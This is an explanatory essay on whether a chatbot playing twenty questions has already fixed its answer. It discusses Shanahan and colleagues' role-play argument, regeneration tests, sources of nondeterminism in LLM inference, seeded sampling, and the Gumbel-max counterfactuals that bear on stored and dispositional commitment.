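# Was the chatbot's answer already fixed? Determinism, dispositions and the twenty-questions argument

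## The twenty-questions argument and what it claims

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking up to twenty yes-or-no questions. When a chatbot plays the first role, its answers often fit together as if it had a particular object in mind, and it names one at the end. This leaves open whether anything had settled on that object before the user asked for it.

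In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (May 2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argued that the chatbot's answer was not already fixed. Murray Shanahan was then at DeepMind and Imperial College London, and Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds were at the research group EleutherAI. They used the game as an analogy for how to describe chatbots in general, arguing that a chatbot never settles on a single character to play, just as it never settles on an object. There are two serious objections. The first is that engineers can run a chatbot with no randomness, and the second is that a commitment need not be a record of anything. To judge either, it helps to know how a chatbot produces a reply.

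### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot is built around a large language model, a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, called the context, the network computes a probability for each token that could come next. Shanahan and colleagues write this as a conditional distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the context and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. Ordinary software around the network then picks one token, appends it to the context and feeds the longer context back in, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

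In a conversation, the context consists of a dialogue prompt, which describes the chatbot's role and is hidden from the user, followed by everything the user and the chatbot have written so far. When the user asks a ninth question, the network processes the prompt, the first eight questions and answers, and the new question. In the simple chatbots that the 2023 paper describes, nothing else carries over from one turn to the next. A secret object would therefore have to be somewhere in that text, or the network would have to arrive at it again from that text at every turn.

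Shkolnikov (2026) sets out the order of causes in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a preprint on how researchers infer deception from what models write. The tokens so far determine the state of the model, the state determines the scores of the possible next tokens, and a rule then selects one of them. The software's choice of rule makes a large difference to the game. Suppose the user has given up and asked for the object, and the network gives "otter" a probability of 0.6, "beaver" 0.3 and "duck" 0.1 (invented figures, which treat each name as one token).

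Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so it prints "otter" every time. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) calls this the simplest decoding strategy. It is also called temperature zero, after the setting that controls how strongly the selection favours likelier tokens.

With sampling, the software draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. Over many repetitions, it prints "otter" about 60% of the time, "beaver" about 30% and "duck" about 10%.

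Computers usually make such draws with a random-number generator, which turns a starting number, the random seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. The same seed gives the same draws, so a chatbot that samples can repeat itself exactly if the context and the rest of the computation are also the same. Working systems do not always meet that condition.

### The argument and the regeneration test

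Shanahan and colleagues present their argument in a few paragraphs of prose. In numbered steps it comes to this:

1. A user starts a game of twenty questions and instructs the chatbot to think of an object without saying what it is.
2. The chatbot answers each question consistently with the answers it has already given.
3. The user gives up and asks for the object, and the chatbot names one that fits all its answers.
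4. The user has the interface generate that last reply again, and the chatbot sometimes names a different object, which also fits all its answers.
5. A player who had really thought of an object at the start would have named the same one both times.
6. The chatbot therefore did not think of an object at the start. It generated its answers, and finally the object, as the game went on.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds submitted the preprint of *Role-play with large language models* (2023) on 25 May 2023. *Nature* accepted the paper on 14 September, after peer review, and put it online on 8 November. The only difference between the two abstracts is that "it is imperative that we develop" became "we must develop", so the stated aims did not change.

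Step 4 is the regeneration test, which returns to an earlier point in the conversation and requests the same reply again. This is impossible in a game between people, because nobody can put a player back in the moment before the reveal. The two runs have the same prompt, questions and answers up to the request for the object, so whatever makes one end in "otter" and the other in "beaver" must arise after that request.

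Shkolnikov describes an especially clear version. The user tells the model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". The experimenter keeps the temperature at zero until the user asks for the number, then raises it for the last reply. Every run is therefore in the same state when the user asks, so if one run contained a choice of 7, all of them would.

It matters how often the object changes, though, and step 4 gives the frequency only as "sometimes". Shkolnikov also points out that sampling can produce an improbable token even when another is much more likely. If a chatbot names an otter in 99 regenerations out of 100, the one beaver may be due to chance, and it would be rash to conclude that nothing had been settled. If the replies spread over a dozen objects, that explanation is hard to defend. Shanahan and his co-authors report no trials, so we can't tell from their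 paper which pattern is typical.

Later measurements are relevant to some of the argument's steps. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of ten numbers or ten entities, told them to select one secretly, and had a second model guess. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked, in the copy only, which item the model had selected. With GPT-4o at temperature zero, the entity it named changed at about 23% of the turns and at least once in every dialogue. This procedure differs from regeneration because the conversation grows between requests. The result shows that the object a model would name can change during a game even when the model's own replies are not random.

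Whether step 2 holds depends on the model. A judging model found no contradictions in GPT-4o's answers, but DeepSeek-v3.1 without its reasoning mode contradicted itself in about 81% of the number games. The argument can still work in such cases, because no object fits contradictory answers, which further weakens the case that the model kept one object in mind throughout.

Shanahan and colleagues also use regeneration in a way that could support the dispositional objection. They imagine a model that names France as the football World Cup champions because its training ended before Argentina won in 2022. Regenerating the reply should produce much the same answer each time, because the outdated information is in the network's weights. If a model is making something up, its answers should vary widely. Here they accept a stable answer as a sign of something lasting in the network, although nobody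 has written "France" in the conversation. They regard regeneration as insufficient for identifying a chatbot that is playing a deceiver, since its lie may be just as stable, and suggest asking the same question in different contexts.

### From an object to a character

Three conclusions stand close together in the paper, and it is easy to accept all of them on the strength of evidence for one.

The narrowest claim is that the chatbot did not choose an object at the start. The regeneration test supports this and somewhat more. It starts just before the reveal, so a wide range of objects is equally strong evidence against a choice at the fifth question or the fifteenth.

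A bolder claim is that a whole set of objects remained possible during the game. Shanahan and colleagues say that the objects consistent with the answers so far exist "in superposition", a metaphor from quantum physics, and that each new answer shrinks the set. This is ambiguous, because many objects are also consistent with the first few answers in a game between two people, even if the player settled on an otter before the first question. That set depends only on the transcript. The superposition is a fact about the chatbot only if the chatbot has a real chance of naming more than one member of the set. Elsewhere in the paper, they define a superposition as a distribution and add that only a tiny part of it has a probability much above zero at any time. Their argument needs this reading. On the invented figures above, the superposition has three members, even if a hundred animals would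 fit the answers.

Shanahan and colleagues' main conclusion is about the chatbot's character. A dialogue prompt may describe a helpful assistant, but many characters would fit that description. In their view, the chatbot keeps a distribution over these characters and narrows it as the conversation proceeds, more like an improvising performer than an actor who has studied a part. They call the characters simulacra, and the model together with its sampling procedure a simulator.

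The step from object to character is an imperfect analogy. The game ends when the chatbot names its object, in a single reply that the user can regenerate. A character shows a little in every reply, and if the user asks the chatbot outright who it is, the answer is part of the performance. The prompt also gives some information about the character, whereas the instruction to think of an object doesn't indicate which one. A chatbot could therefore be quite settled in character and unsettled about its object. The game illustrates what it would mean for a character to remain open, but other evidence would be needed to show that it does. The authors' cautious wording allows for this. They say that one can think of the chatbot in this way, but they also keep the simpler metaphor of a single character and recommend moving between the two.

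Shanahan has since repeated the conclusion about character. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) bases it on the "stochastic nature of the sampling process", meaning the random selection of tokens. He gives the same reason in *Large Language Models*, an overview of his own work, where he says that the role-play view draws heavily on "Simulators", an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) again describes a distribution over characters, and users who return to earlier points in a conversation and continue differently. Because he bases the conclusion on sampling, an objection that removes the randomness challenges the reason he gives for it.

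### What the authors leave open

Shanahan and colleagues limit their claims to the base model, which is the network after its initial training on text and before fine-tuning, the further training that makes it a polite and useful assistant. They call the effect of fine-tuning on their metaphor "unclear" and allow that the line between simulator and simulacra may begin to break down. This restriction is a little inconsistent with the game itself, because their example of a chatbot there is ChatGPT, a fine-tuned product. The restriction probably matters more for characters than for objects. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* contrasts base models, which tend to drift between voices and personalities, with commercial assistants, which are trained by their developers towards a specific role and keep to it fairly robustly.

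They also take no position on whether a network represents its simulacra internally, in superposition or otherwise. They aim to provide a vocabulary for describing behaviour, so their argument does not rule out a trace of a particular object in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a context.

According to a footnote, though, the lack of a chosen object is "easily overcome". The chatbot could write the object down in a monologue hidden from the user, or put it into the visible conversation in code. Many recent models do write hidden reasoning before they reply, but *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard chat interfaces discard it between turns, so an object chosen there would be lost by the next question. In 2025, Shanahan explicitly left reasoning, tool use and memory between conversations out of his account.

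### Two objections and two kinds of commitment

If the software uses greedy decoding, which picks every token by a fixed rule, or samples with the same seed each time, then regenerating the last reply yields the same object. According to the objection from determinism, this means the answer was already fixed before the user asked for it.

According to the objection from dispositions, a network that would answer any question as if it were about an otter is committed to the otter, even if the word appears nowhere in the conversation or in the network's internal state.

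Both objections are about the chatbot's answer policy, not just the one conversation that takes place. An answer policy is the rule that gives the chatbot's reply, or the probability of each reply, for every possible conversation history, including the many that will never occur.

A stored commitment is a chosen object that is recorded somewhere, in text or in the network's internal state, and used to produce later answers. A chatbot that writes "otter" in a hidden note has no stored commitment if the note doesn't affect what it says afterwards.

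A dispositional commitment is an answer policy whose replies to every possible series of questions fit the same object, whether or not that object is recorded anywhere. A chatbot that reads its note at every turn and answers zoology questions correctly has both a stored and a dispositional commitment. One that reads the note but wrongly denies that otters eat fish has only a stored commitment, because some of its possible answers do not fit an otter. A chatbot with no note or internal record, whose training happens to make its answers fit an otter whatever it is asked, has only a dispositional commitment. Regenerating the final reply could not establish this last case, because it tests the policy only at the end of one series of questions. One would also have to go back and ask different questions.

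## Checking whether the system is deterministic at all

The objection from determinism rests on the factual premise that a chatbot using greedy decoding or a fixed seed always gives the same reply to the same conversation. Anyone can test this by sending the same request many times. On ordinary servers the premise is often false, even at temperature zero.

### What temperature zero and a seed control

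A network gives each possible next token a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose that "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers and that the score for "yes" is 0.1 higher. At a temperature of 1, "yes" has a probability of about 52.5%. At 0.1 it has 73%, and at 0.01 it has 99.995%. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so programmers have the software skip it and use greedy decoding instead.

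That rule uses no random numbers, but it is only as repeatable as the scores. It picks the top-scoring option whether the lead is 0.1 or 0.0001, so when the lead is small, a slight change in the scores on a second run can change the pick.

A seed has the same weakness. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, describes a seeded reply as a deterministic function of its inputs. Those inputs include the weights, the context, the decoding procedure, the state of the random-number generator and the numerical environment of the computation. The seed fixes only the generator's state. For example, the software might print "yes" whenever its random draw is below the probability of "yes", with a seed that makes the draw 0.59995 every time. If the network computes that probability as 0.6000 on one run and 0.5999 on the next, the chatbot answers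 "yes" and then "no".

The context can also change without the user noticing. According to Hydari and Iqbal, a service may insert retrieved documents, stored memories, tool results and the current time into it, among other things. The second request then isn't really the same as the first.

### Why the scores change

Computers store most of these numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of addition can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), shows that adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. He also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

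A server may change the order depending on how many rows of numbers it processes together. He multiplied a single row on its own on a GPU, the kind of processor that runs most large models, and then multiplied the same row along with 2,047 others. The results for that row differed. He argues that a more common explanation is wrong for language models, namely that a GPU's many cores finish at unpredictable times and the machine adds up their results as they arrive. When he multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

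The cause is batching, in which a server saves time by processing several users' requests together. If the batch is large, each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. If it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and combine the partial totals. The order of addition therefore depends on the number of requests in the batch, which depends on how busy the server is.

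### How a rounding error can change the animal

In one game, the user asks, "Does it have fur?" To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the computer keeps three significant digits after every addition. The score for "yes" is the sum of 10.0 and four contributions of 0.04, and the score for "no" is the sum of 10.0 and 0.1.

| | Busy server: one core adds in sequence | Quiet server: a second core adds the small numbers first |
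|---|---|---|
| Score for "yes" | 10.0 + 0.04 rounds to 10.0, four times over: **10.0** | 10.0 + 0.16 rounds to **10.2** |
| Score for "no" | **10.1** | **10.1** |
| Reply under greedy decoding | "No" | "Yes" |

The exact total for "yes" is 10.16, so the busy server picks the wrong token. Real systems usually keep more digits while adding, so their discrepancies are much smaller and change a reply only when two tokens have nearly equal scores.

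Once rounding errors change an answer, though, the effect is no longer small. The next question follows a "Yes" in one game and a "No" in the other, so a chatbot that stays consistent with its answers will end with an otter or a beaver in the first game and perhaps a duck in the second, even without further rounding errors. If the context contains the word "otter", a competent model would give "yes" a large lead, so near-ties are more likely in a game where nothing has settled the object.

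Regenerating a reply adds another source of variation. During a conversation, the server usually caches its intermediate results for the earlier text. By the time the user asks for the last reply again, the server may have discarded those results and have to recompute them, processing in one pass the earlier answers that it originally produced token by token. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared these two routes on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public weights, using the standard settings of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The full set of scores matched to the last bit in only 53 of 384 comparisons. This test is stricter than comparing words, and most of the mismatches may have left the top token unchanged.

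### How often replies differ

The best-known measurement is also in the Thinking Machines Lab article. It used 1,000 replies, each 1,000 tokens long, from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large model with public weights. The prompt was "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and the temperature was zero. There were 80 distinct replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then gave Feynman's birthplace, which 992 wrote as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". He then replaced the GPU routines with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical, which is strong evidence that he had found the cause.

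The result may not carry over directly to twenty questions. The number 80 reflects long replies with many chances to diverge, whereas a yes-or-no answer is only a token or two long. An entire game may contain fewer generated tokens than the stretch on which all of the Feynman replies agreed. But a short check can easily miss a rare difference. If a reply differs in eight runs out of 1,000, someone who repeats the request 50 times has about a two-thirds chance of seeing no difference, and would need roughly 375 repetitions for a 95% chance of seeing one. These figures assume that the runs are independent, which may not be true of requests sent within the same minute when traffic is low.

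Short final answers do change in practice. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, ran the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark through SGLang, another serving program, with greedy decoding. Changing only the server load changed the answers to 33 of them, or 2.5%. The models wrote out their working first, so an early difference could grow before they reached an answer. The same could happen to a chatbot that reasons before each answer in a guessing game.

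### The price of repeatability

Servers run nondeterministically because it is faster. In He's speed test, a smaller Qwen model produced 1,000 short replies in 26 seconds with vLLM's standard settings. His first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic version of SGLang that built on his work, and vLLM now also has a batch-invariant mode.

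Engineers spent much of 2026 trying to make deterministic operation faster. Gond and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-42* that a single request requiring determinism can cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, because all the other requests have to use the slower routines too. They suggested in January that this may be why deterministic operation was largely confined to debugging and verification. They propose generating text quickly, checking it against a reproducible computation and going back if the two disagree.

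In *CoRun*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that batch-invariant routines reduced throughput by up to 74%. They noticed that most of the fast routines already give a request the same result at any position in a batch if the batch keeps the same shape, so their system pads batches to keep the shape constant. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the size and layout of the batch and uses the standard routines unchanged.

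The *Detent* paper reports the smallest slowdown. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, whereas their own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Their system lets the server keep many of its fast routines but keeps batch size from affecting which one it picks. All of these figures come from people measuring their own designs on different models and workloads, so they don't give a fair ranking, but they do suggest that speed is becoming a weaker reason to accept variation.

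A setting's name also doesn't guarantee that the system is deterministic. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of both programs on two models. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons in every category, including the batch-size test. The researchers don't call these failures bugs, since the modes may still do what their designers intended.

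Their own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they provide a machine-checked proof that scheduling and caching cannot change its scores. The proof assumes that the compiler and GPU work correctly. The guarantee holds only for one fixed configuration, so it doesn't cover a different type of GPU or a new version of the compiler.

### What current services let users set

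All of this assumes that someone can ask for greedy decoding in the first place. For several leading models of late 2026, developers can't.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove the temperature setting from any request in which the model reasons before replying. Reasoning can't be turned off on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so temperature is unavailable on both. It appears to remain available on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna when reasoning is off. Token probabilities, which would show whether "yes" and "no" had been nearly equally likely, are also unavailable whenever the model reasons. The guide doesn't mention a seed or guarantee that replies will repeat.

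Anthropic has gone further and stopped developers from changing the temperature on some models. According to its *Migration guide*, Claude Sonnet 5, as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, including Opus 5, return an error for any value but the default. The guide also notes that temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on the earlier models that accepted it. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, which the guide's words "or later" would cover if the company has kept the rule.

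Cohere, another model developer, is less cautious. Its help page *Temperature* says that a temperature of zero "will always yield the same output". This is true of greedy decoding in theory, but it would hold on a shared server only if Cohere had also dealt with batching and the other causes above, which setting the temperature to zero does not do.

### What the objection may assume

Determinism is a reasonable idealisation, and under controlled conditions it can be literally true. A researcher can download a model with public weights, keep the hardware and software unchanged, and run one game at a time with greedy decoding and the same caching on every run. The numbers should then be added in the same order each time, so the replies should be the same too. An objector who has this set-up in mind can fairly assume that the system is deterministic.

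The premise is much less secure for a commercial chatbot, because the reply to the ninth question may depend on how many other people are using the service when that question arrives. He agrees that the server is still deterministic if we count everybody's requests as its input. But nothing in the first eight turns determines how many people will be using the service, so this kind of determinism gives no reason to say that the conversation had already fixed the answer.

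Variation on the server doesn't give much support to Shanahan and colleagues' argument either. It matters when the chatbot's top choices are nearly tied, but a chatbot that strongly favours "otter" will keep naming an otter however the server rounds its sums. If regenerating the answer at an ordinary temperature produces a dozen different animals, sampling is a much more likely cause than rounding.

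Server variation affects how to read two of the experiments described earlier. In Shkolnikov's secret-number test, runs on a shared server would contain the same text when the user asks for the number, but the network's activations might differ slightly. Server variation could also account for some of the item changes that Luo and colleagues recorded with GPT-4o. Asking for the item several times from each copied conversation, without adding a new question, would show how many it accounts for.

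## What greedy decoding or a fixed seed settles in advance

The objection from determinism is about chatbots that really are deterministic, so the fairest way to judge it is to suppose a researcher has set one up.

### The objection with nothing left to chance

If a chatbot uses greedy decoding or a fixed seed, a user who regenerates its last reply a thousand times will read "otter" every time, just as if the chatbot had thought of an otter at the start. Regenerating the reply therefore no longer provides evidence against an early choice.

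The objector can also point out that the network computes the same probabilities whether the randomness is on or off. If the object varies only when the software adds random numbers, the variation seems to come from those numbers.

Work on causation in language models also helps the objector. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describes a model at temperature zero as a function, Y = f(X), where X is the prompt and Y is the output. To learn what the model would have written in response to a different prompt, we only have to run it on that prompt. So in the game, every question the user could ask, in every possible order, has a definite reply before the user has asked anything, which seems to be what "already fixed" means.

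With greedy decoding or a fixed seed, regenerating the chatbot's answer would return the same object whether or not the chatbot had chosen one. The objector is therefore right that regeneration can't show that a deterministic chatbot failed to choose an object. But for the same reason, it can't show that the chatbot did choose one without a further premise.

### Thinking of a number

In an online discussion in early 2023, a commenter proposed a number version of the game. The user tells ChatGPT to think of a number between 1 and 100 without revealing it and to say only "Ready", then asks yes-or-no questions. The commenter wanted to know whether ChatGPT has chosen a number once it says "Ready", and whether the user's questions could influence which number it is.

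The commenter's own view was that there is no number at that point and that one emerges during the questioning, so different questions could lead to a different number even with the same random seed on a deterministic computer. A second commenter agreed and thought the model almost certainly wouldn't choose a number at "Ready" even at temperature zero.

The first commenter then changed the experiment so that the model writes the questions as well as the answers. The second commenter still thought that a model that samples has not chosen a number at "Ready", but now accepted that a model at temperature zero has.

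This change of verdict is puzzling because the chatbot is the same in both cases. It runs at temperature zero with the same weights, and its context up to "Ready" could be the same too. The only difference is whether someone outside can still decide what to ask. A model that had really chosen a number would have done so no matter who was going to write the questions. The second commenter seems to have used "chosen" in two senses, meaning in the first case a number that would stay the same whatever was asked, and in the second a number that the rest of the text was bound to reach.

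The two sides disagree about how the model would have answered other questions, and with a deterministic model anyone can go back to "Ready" and ask them. Another participant dismissed the dispute as unscientific, arguing that neither side can prove the other wrong as long as the model gives correct answers, but this overlooks that test.

### Cat or coin

A small program that uses no random numbers shows how a deterministic player can lack a commitment. It starts with two candidates, a cat, which is alive but not metal, and a coin, which is metal but not alive. It answers "yes" whenever a remaining candidate allows it, then drops any candidate that doesn't fit the answer.

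| | User asks "Is it alive?" first | User asks "Is it metal?" first |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | "Yes", which leaves only the cat | "Yes", which leaves only the coin |
| Second question and answer | "Is it metal?" "No" | "Is it alive?" "No" |
| Object named at the end | Cat | Coin |

Within each game, the answers are consistent, the object fits them, and regenerating the last reply returns the same object every time. But the program can't have chosen the cat before the first question, because the same program in the same starting state names the coin if the user asks the questions in reverse order.

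Let q be an ordered series of questions, and let o(q) be the object the chatbot names after it. If the chatbot is deterministic, o(q) has exactly one value for each q. If the chatbot is committed to one object from the start, o(q) must also have the same value for every q, and all the answers along the way must be true of that object. Determinism gives no reason to expect this. The objection mistakenly goes from "each series of questions leads to one object" to "every series of questions leads to the same object". The same reasoning would go from "everyone has a mother" to "someone is everyone's mother".

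After the program's first answer, only one candidate remains, and no later question can change it. The answer is therefore fixed before the user asks for the object, although it wasn't fixed when the game began. With a longer list of candidates, narrowing it to one would usually take more questions.

Programmers have built players of this kind for hangman, a game in which one player thinks of a word and the other guesses its letters. In evil hangman, a well-known programming exercise, students write a version that keeps a list of possible words instead of choosing one. After each guess, the program groups the remaining words by where the guessed letter appears in them, keeps the largest group, and shows the player the matching pattern of letters and blanks.

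Suppose the list is bat, cat, cot, dog and pig. If the player guesses A, three words lack the letter and two have it in the middle, so the program reports that there is no A and keeps cot, dog and pig. A guess of O then leaves cot and dog. If the player guesses O first, the program keeps the largest group, which is bat, cat and pig, and a guess of A then leaves bat and cat. The same two guesses in a different order leave sets with no word in common. The program therefore had no secret word at the start, even though it is deterministic as long as it has a fixed rule for breaking ties.

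These programs prove only that a program can be deterministic without having committed to an object. A language model doesn't have to work like evil hangman, and a particular model's answers might fit the same object whatever the user asks. We can't tell whether they do just from knowing that the model uses greedy decoding.

### When the questions are fixed as well

The objector might reply that in any actual game the user asks only one series of questions. If those questions are also determined, only one object is possible.

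Suppose a second program plays the user and always asks "Is it alive?" before "Is it metal?" The two programs together then determine the whole game, and anyone who has read both can predict before it starts that it will end at the cat. The answering program doesn't determine this outcome alone, because the same program would end at the coin if the questioner asked about metal first.

Similarly, two deterministic chess programs that always start from the same settings play the same game every time, so the final position is determined before the first move. The moves produce that position, but neither program has chosen it or uses it to choose a move. In twenty questions, an answerer who has really chosen a cat says that the object is alive because of that choice, whereas the program in the cat-and-coin game ends at the cat because it said that the object was alive.

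The same applies to a model that writes both sides of the number game at temperature zero. The number at the end is determined as soon as "Ready" appears, which is probably what the second commenter meant. This doesn't show that any of the answers depended on that number. If someone interrupted the text and replaced one of the model's questions, the rest of the game might lead to another number.

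In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain why rerunning such a text can't settle the matter. They study a model that writes a few lines of working and then a verdict of "yes" or "no", and they want to know when its preference for one verdict becomes stable. They can't find out by returning to various points in the working and letting the model continue with greedy decoding, because the verdict will never change. At each point on the original path, the software picks the most probable next token, which is the token it picked before, so it follows the same path to the same verdict. Determinism guarantees this result whatever is going on in the model.

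The proof carries over to twenty questions if the user repeats the same questions. Replaying all twenty from the start would produce the otter again, but that doesn't show that the chatbot had chosen the otter before the first question. By the same reasoning, replaying one game would show that the program had chosen the cat at the start, and replaying the other would show that it had chosen the coin. It can't have chosen both, since both games begin in exactly the same state.

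Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the model's probabilities for the two verdicts at each point in its working. Determinism doesn't fix the result of this comparison, because a deterministic model could favour "no" halfway through and still end with "yes".

### Keeping the random numbers and changing the text

Most chatbots sample, so an objector will want to extend the argument to them. Beckers describes two interpretations of sampling. On the literal interpretation, a computer's random numbers come from a deterministic generator, so a chatbot that samples is also deterministic once it has a fixed seed. On the idealised interpretation, each token is a truly random draw, regardless of how the software produces it. An objector who relies on seeds needs the literal interpretation.

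Two groups had already worked out how to keep the random numbers fixed while changing the text or the model. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, treat the choice of a token as a function of the network's probabilities and random numbers called noise. They generate a text, store the state of the random-number generator at each token, change a word, and regenerate everything after that word with the same noise. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, start from a finished text and draw noise values that could have produced it. They then run an altered version of the model with those values. In both cases the text is completely determined once the noise is given, as the objector's argument requires.

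Reusing the noise can preserve some of the original text after an edit. In one test by Chatzi and colleagues, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. The next sentence stayed the same when the model reused the old noise, but with new noise the story began to differ after a few words. In a larger test with 2,000 prompts and two models, texts that reused the noise were also closer to the originals on average.

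It didn't preserve the ending, though. Captain Maeve wishes for her lost love, and he comes back. When the researchers kept the name Lyra but changed "the endless sea" to "the endless blue", the sad ending again became a happy reunion. The seed had settled how Lyra's story would end only for one exact opening.

Using the same seed doesn't guarantee that each position in the text gets the same random number. Chatzi and colleagues point out that restarting from a partly finished text shifts the random numbers relative to the tokens. The same could happen in a game of twenty questions if all the replies draw on one series of random numbers. If the chatbot answers the first question with "Yes" in one game and "No, it isn't" in another, the second answer will start at a different place in the series because the first answers differ in length.

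### The same draw can mean "yes" or "no"

A more basic difficulty is that a random number doesn't select a word without a rule for converting it. Under one common rule, the sampler lists the possible tokens, adds up their probabilities from the top until the total reaches the random number, and gives the token where it stopped as the reply.

Suppose the draw is 0.6, and the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" a probability of 0.45. If the software lists "yes" first, the total after "yes" is 0.55, which is less than 0.6, so the reply is "no". If it lists "no" first, the total after "no" is 0.45, which is also less than 0.6, so the reply is "yes". The two orderings produce opposite replies with this seed, even though both produce "yes" 55% of the time over many draws.

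The actual conversation may not reveal which version is running. Suppose the user asked "Is it alive?" and the network gave "yes" a probability of 0.8. With a draw of 0.6, both versions output "yes". If the user had asked "Is it metal?" instead, with the probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, one version would have output "no" and the other "yes". So someone who knew the seed, all the probabilities and the actual reply would still need to know the order of the list to work out what the chatbot would have said to the other question. Chatzi and colleagues point out more generally that different sampling rules can match the same probabilities and still produce different counterfactual texts. Ravfogel and colleagues call the order of the list arbitrary.

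Both groups prefer a rule that doesn't depend on a list, known as the Gumbel-max trick. The software gives every token t its own random number gₜ, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability pₜ, and picks the token with the highest total:

reply = the token t with the largest value of log pₜ + gₜ

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token is chosen with exactly its assigned probability.

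The Gumbel-max trick behaves more sensibly than a draw from an ordered list when the probabilities change. With the earlier probabilities for the last reply, 0.6 for "otter", 0.3 for "beaver" and 0.1 for "duck", listed in that order, a draw of 0.65 gives "beaver". If a small change to the conversation makes the probabilities 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01, the same draw gives "otter", even though "otter" is still twice as likely as "beaver". With the Gumbel-max trick, the totals for "otter" and "beaver" would rise by the same amount and the total for "duck" would fall, so a reply of "beaver" would stay the same. Researchers call this property counterfactual stability.

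The choice between the two rules affects how often a small change in a model's probabilities changes the token it picks. *Gumbel Substitution* (2026) compares the copy of a model that generates text with the copy that its developers are training. In one condition, the two copies' probabilities differed by about 1.2% in total. Given the same random numbers, they picked different tokens at 3.7% of the positions where chance played a part when they used a list, and at about 1.6% when they used the Gumbel-max trick. The list produces more mismatches because small differences in the probabilities of many unlikely tokens near the top add up and move the boundaries of the likely tokens below them.

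With the Gumbel-max trick, the software draws new random numbers for every position in the text, so the seed doesn't act like a preference for one object throughout the game. If the random number for "otter" is very large at the final reply, the chatbot will probably say "otter". But that number has no effect on the earlier yes-or-no answers, which may already have ruled an otter out.

It is also debatable whether the trick reveals what a chatbot would have said or only stipulates it. Ravfogel and colleagues defend it by citing a long-standing model of human choice, in which each option has a fixed value plus its own random noise, but they acknowledge that other rules are also counterfactually stable. Beckers objects that the method assumes one can replace a model's sampling procedure without changing the model. He prefers the idealised interpretation, on which the actual reply to one prompt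 carries no information about the reply to another. On that view, the chatbot would have said "yes" to "Is it metal?" with a probability of 55%, and there is no further fact for a seed to determine. This seems the better description of a chatbot whose software picks a new seed for every reply. If the user has fixed both the seed and the sampling rule, though, the literal interpretation is available, and it is reasonable to ask which answer the seed determined.

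### A seed can fix a word without fixing an object

Suppose a chatbot is playing twenty questions and the only possible objects are a cat and a coin. Whether the user's first question is "Is it alive?" or "Is it metal?", the chatbot gives "yes" a probability of 50%, and its later answers stay consistent with its first. The software lists "yes" first, so a random draw of up to 0.5 means "yes". A second program, by comparison, uses its first draw to pick the object, choosing the cat if the draw is up to 0.5 and the coin if it is higher, and then answers every question truthfully.

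| First draw | Order of questions | Chatbot that samples each answer | Program that draws an object first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Alive, then metal | Cat | Cat |
| 0.3 | Metal, then alive | Coin | Cat |
| 0.8 | Alive, then metal | Coin | Coin |
| 0.8 | Metal, then alive | Cat | Coin |

Over many seeds, both systems end with the cat in half of their games, whichever order the user chooses, so someone who read thousands of transcripts would find no difference between them. But for any single seed, reversing the questions always changes the chatbot's object and never the program's. This is an example of a general result that Ravfogel and colleagues take from the theory of causation, that two models can predict the same effects for every intervention but differ on what would have happened in a particular case.

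The seed fixed the chatbot's draw at 0.3, so the first word of its reply was going to be "yes" to either question. That is evidence against a commitment to an object, because a player who has a cat in mind must give the two questions opposite answers.

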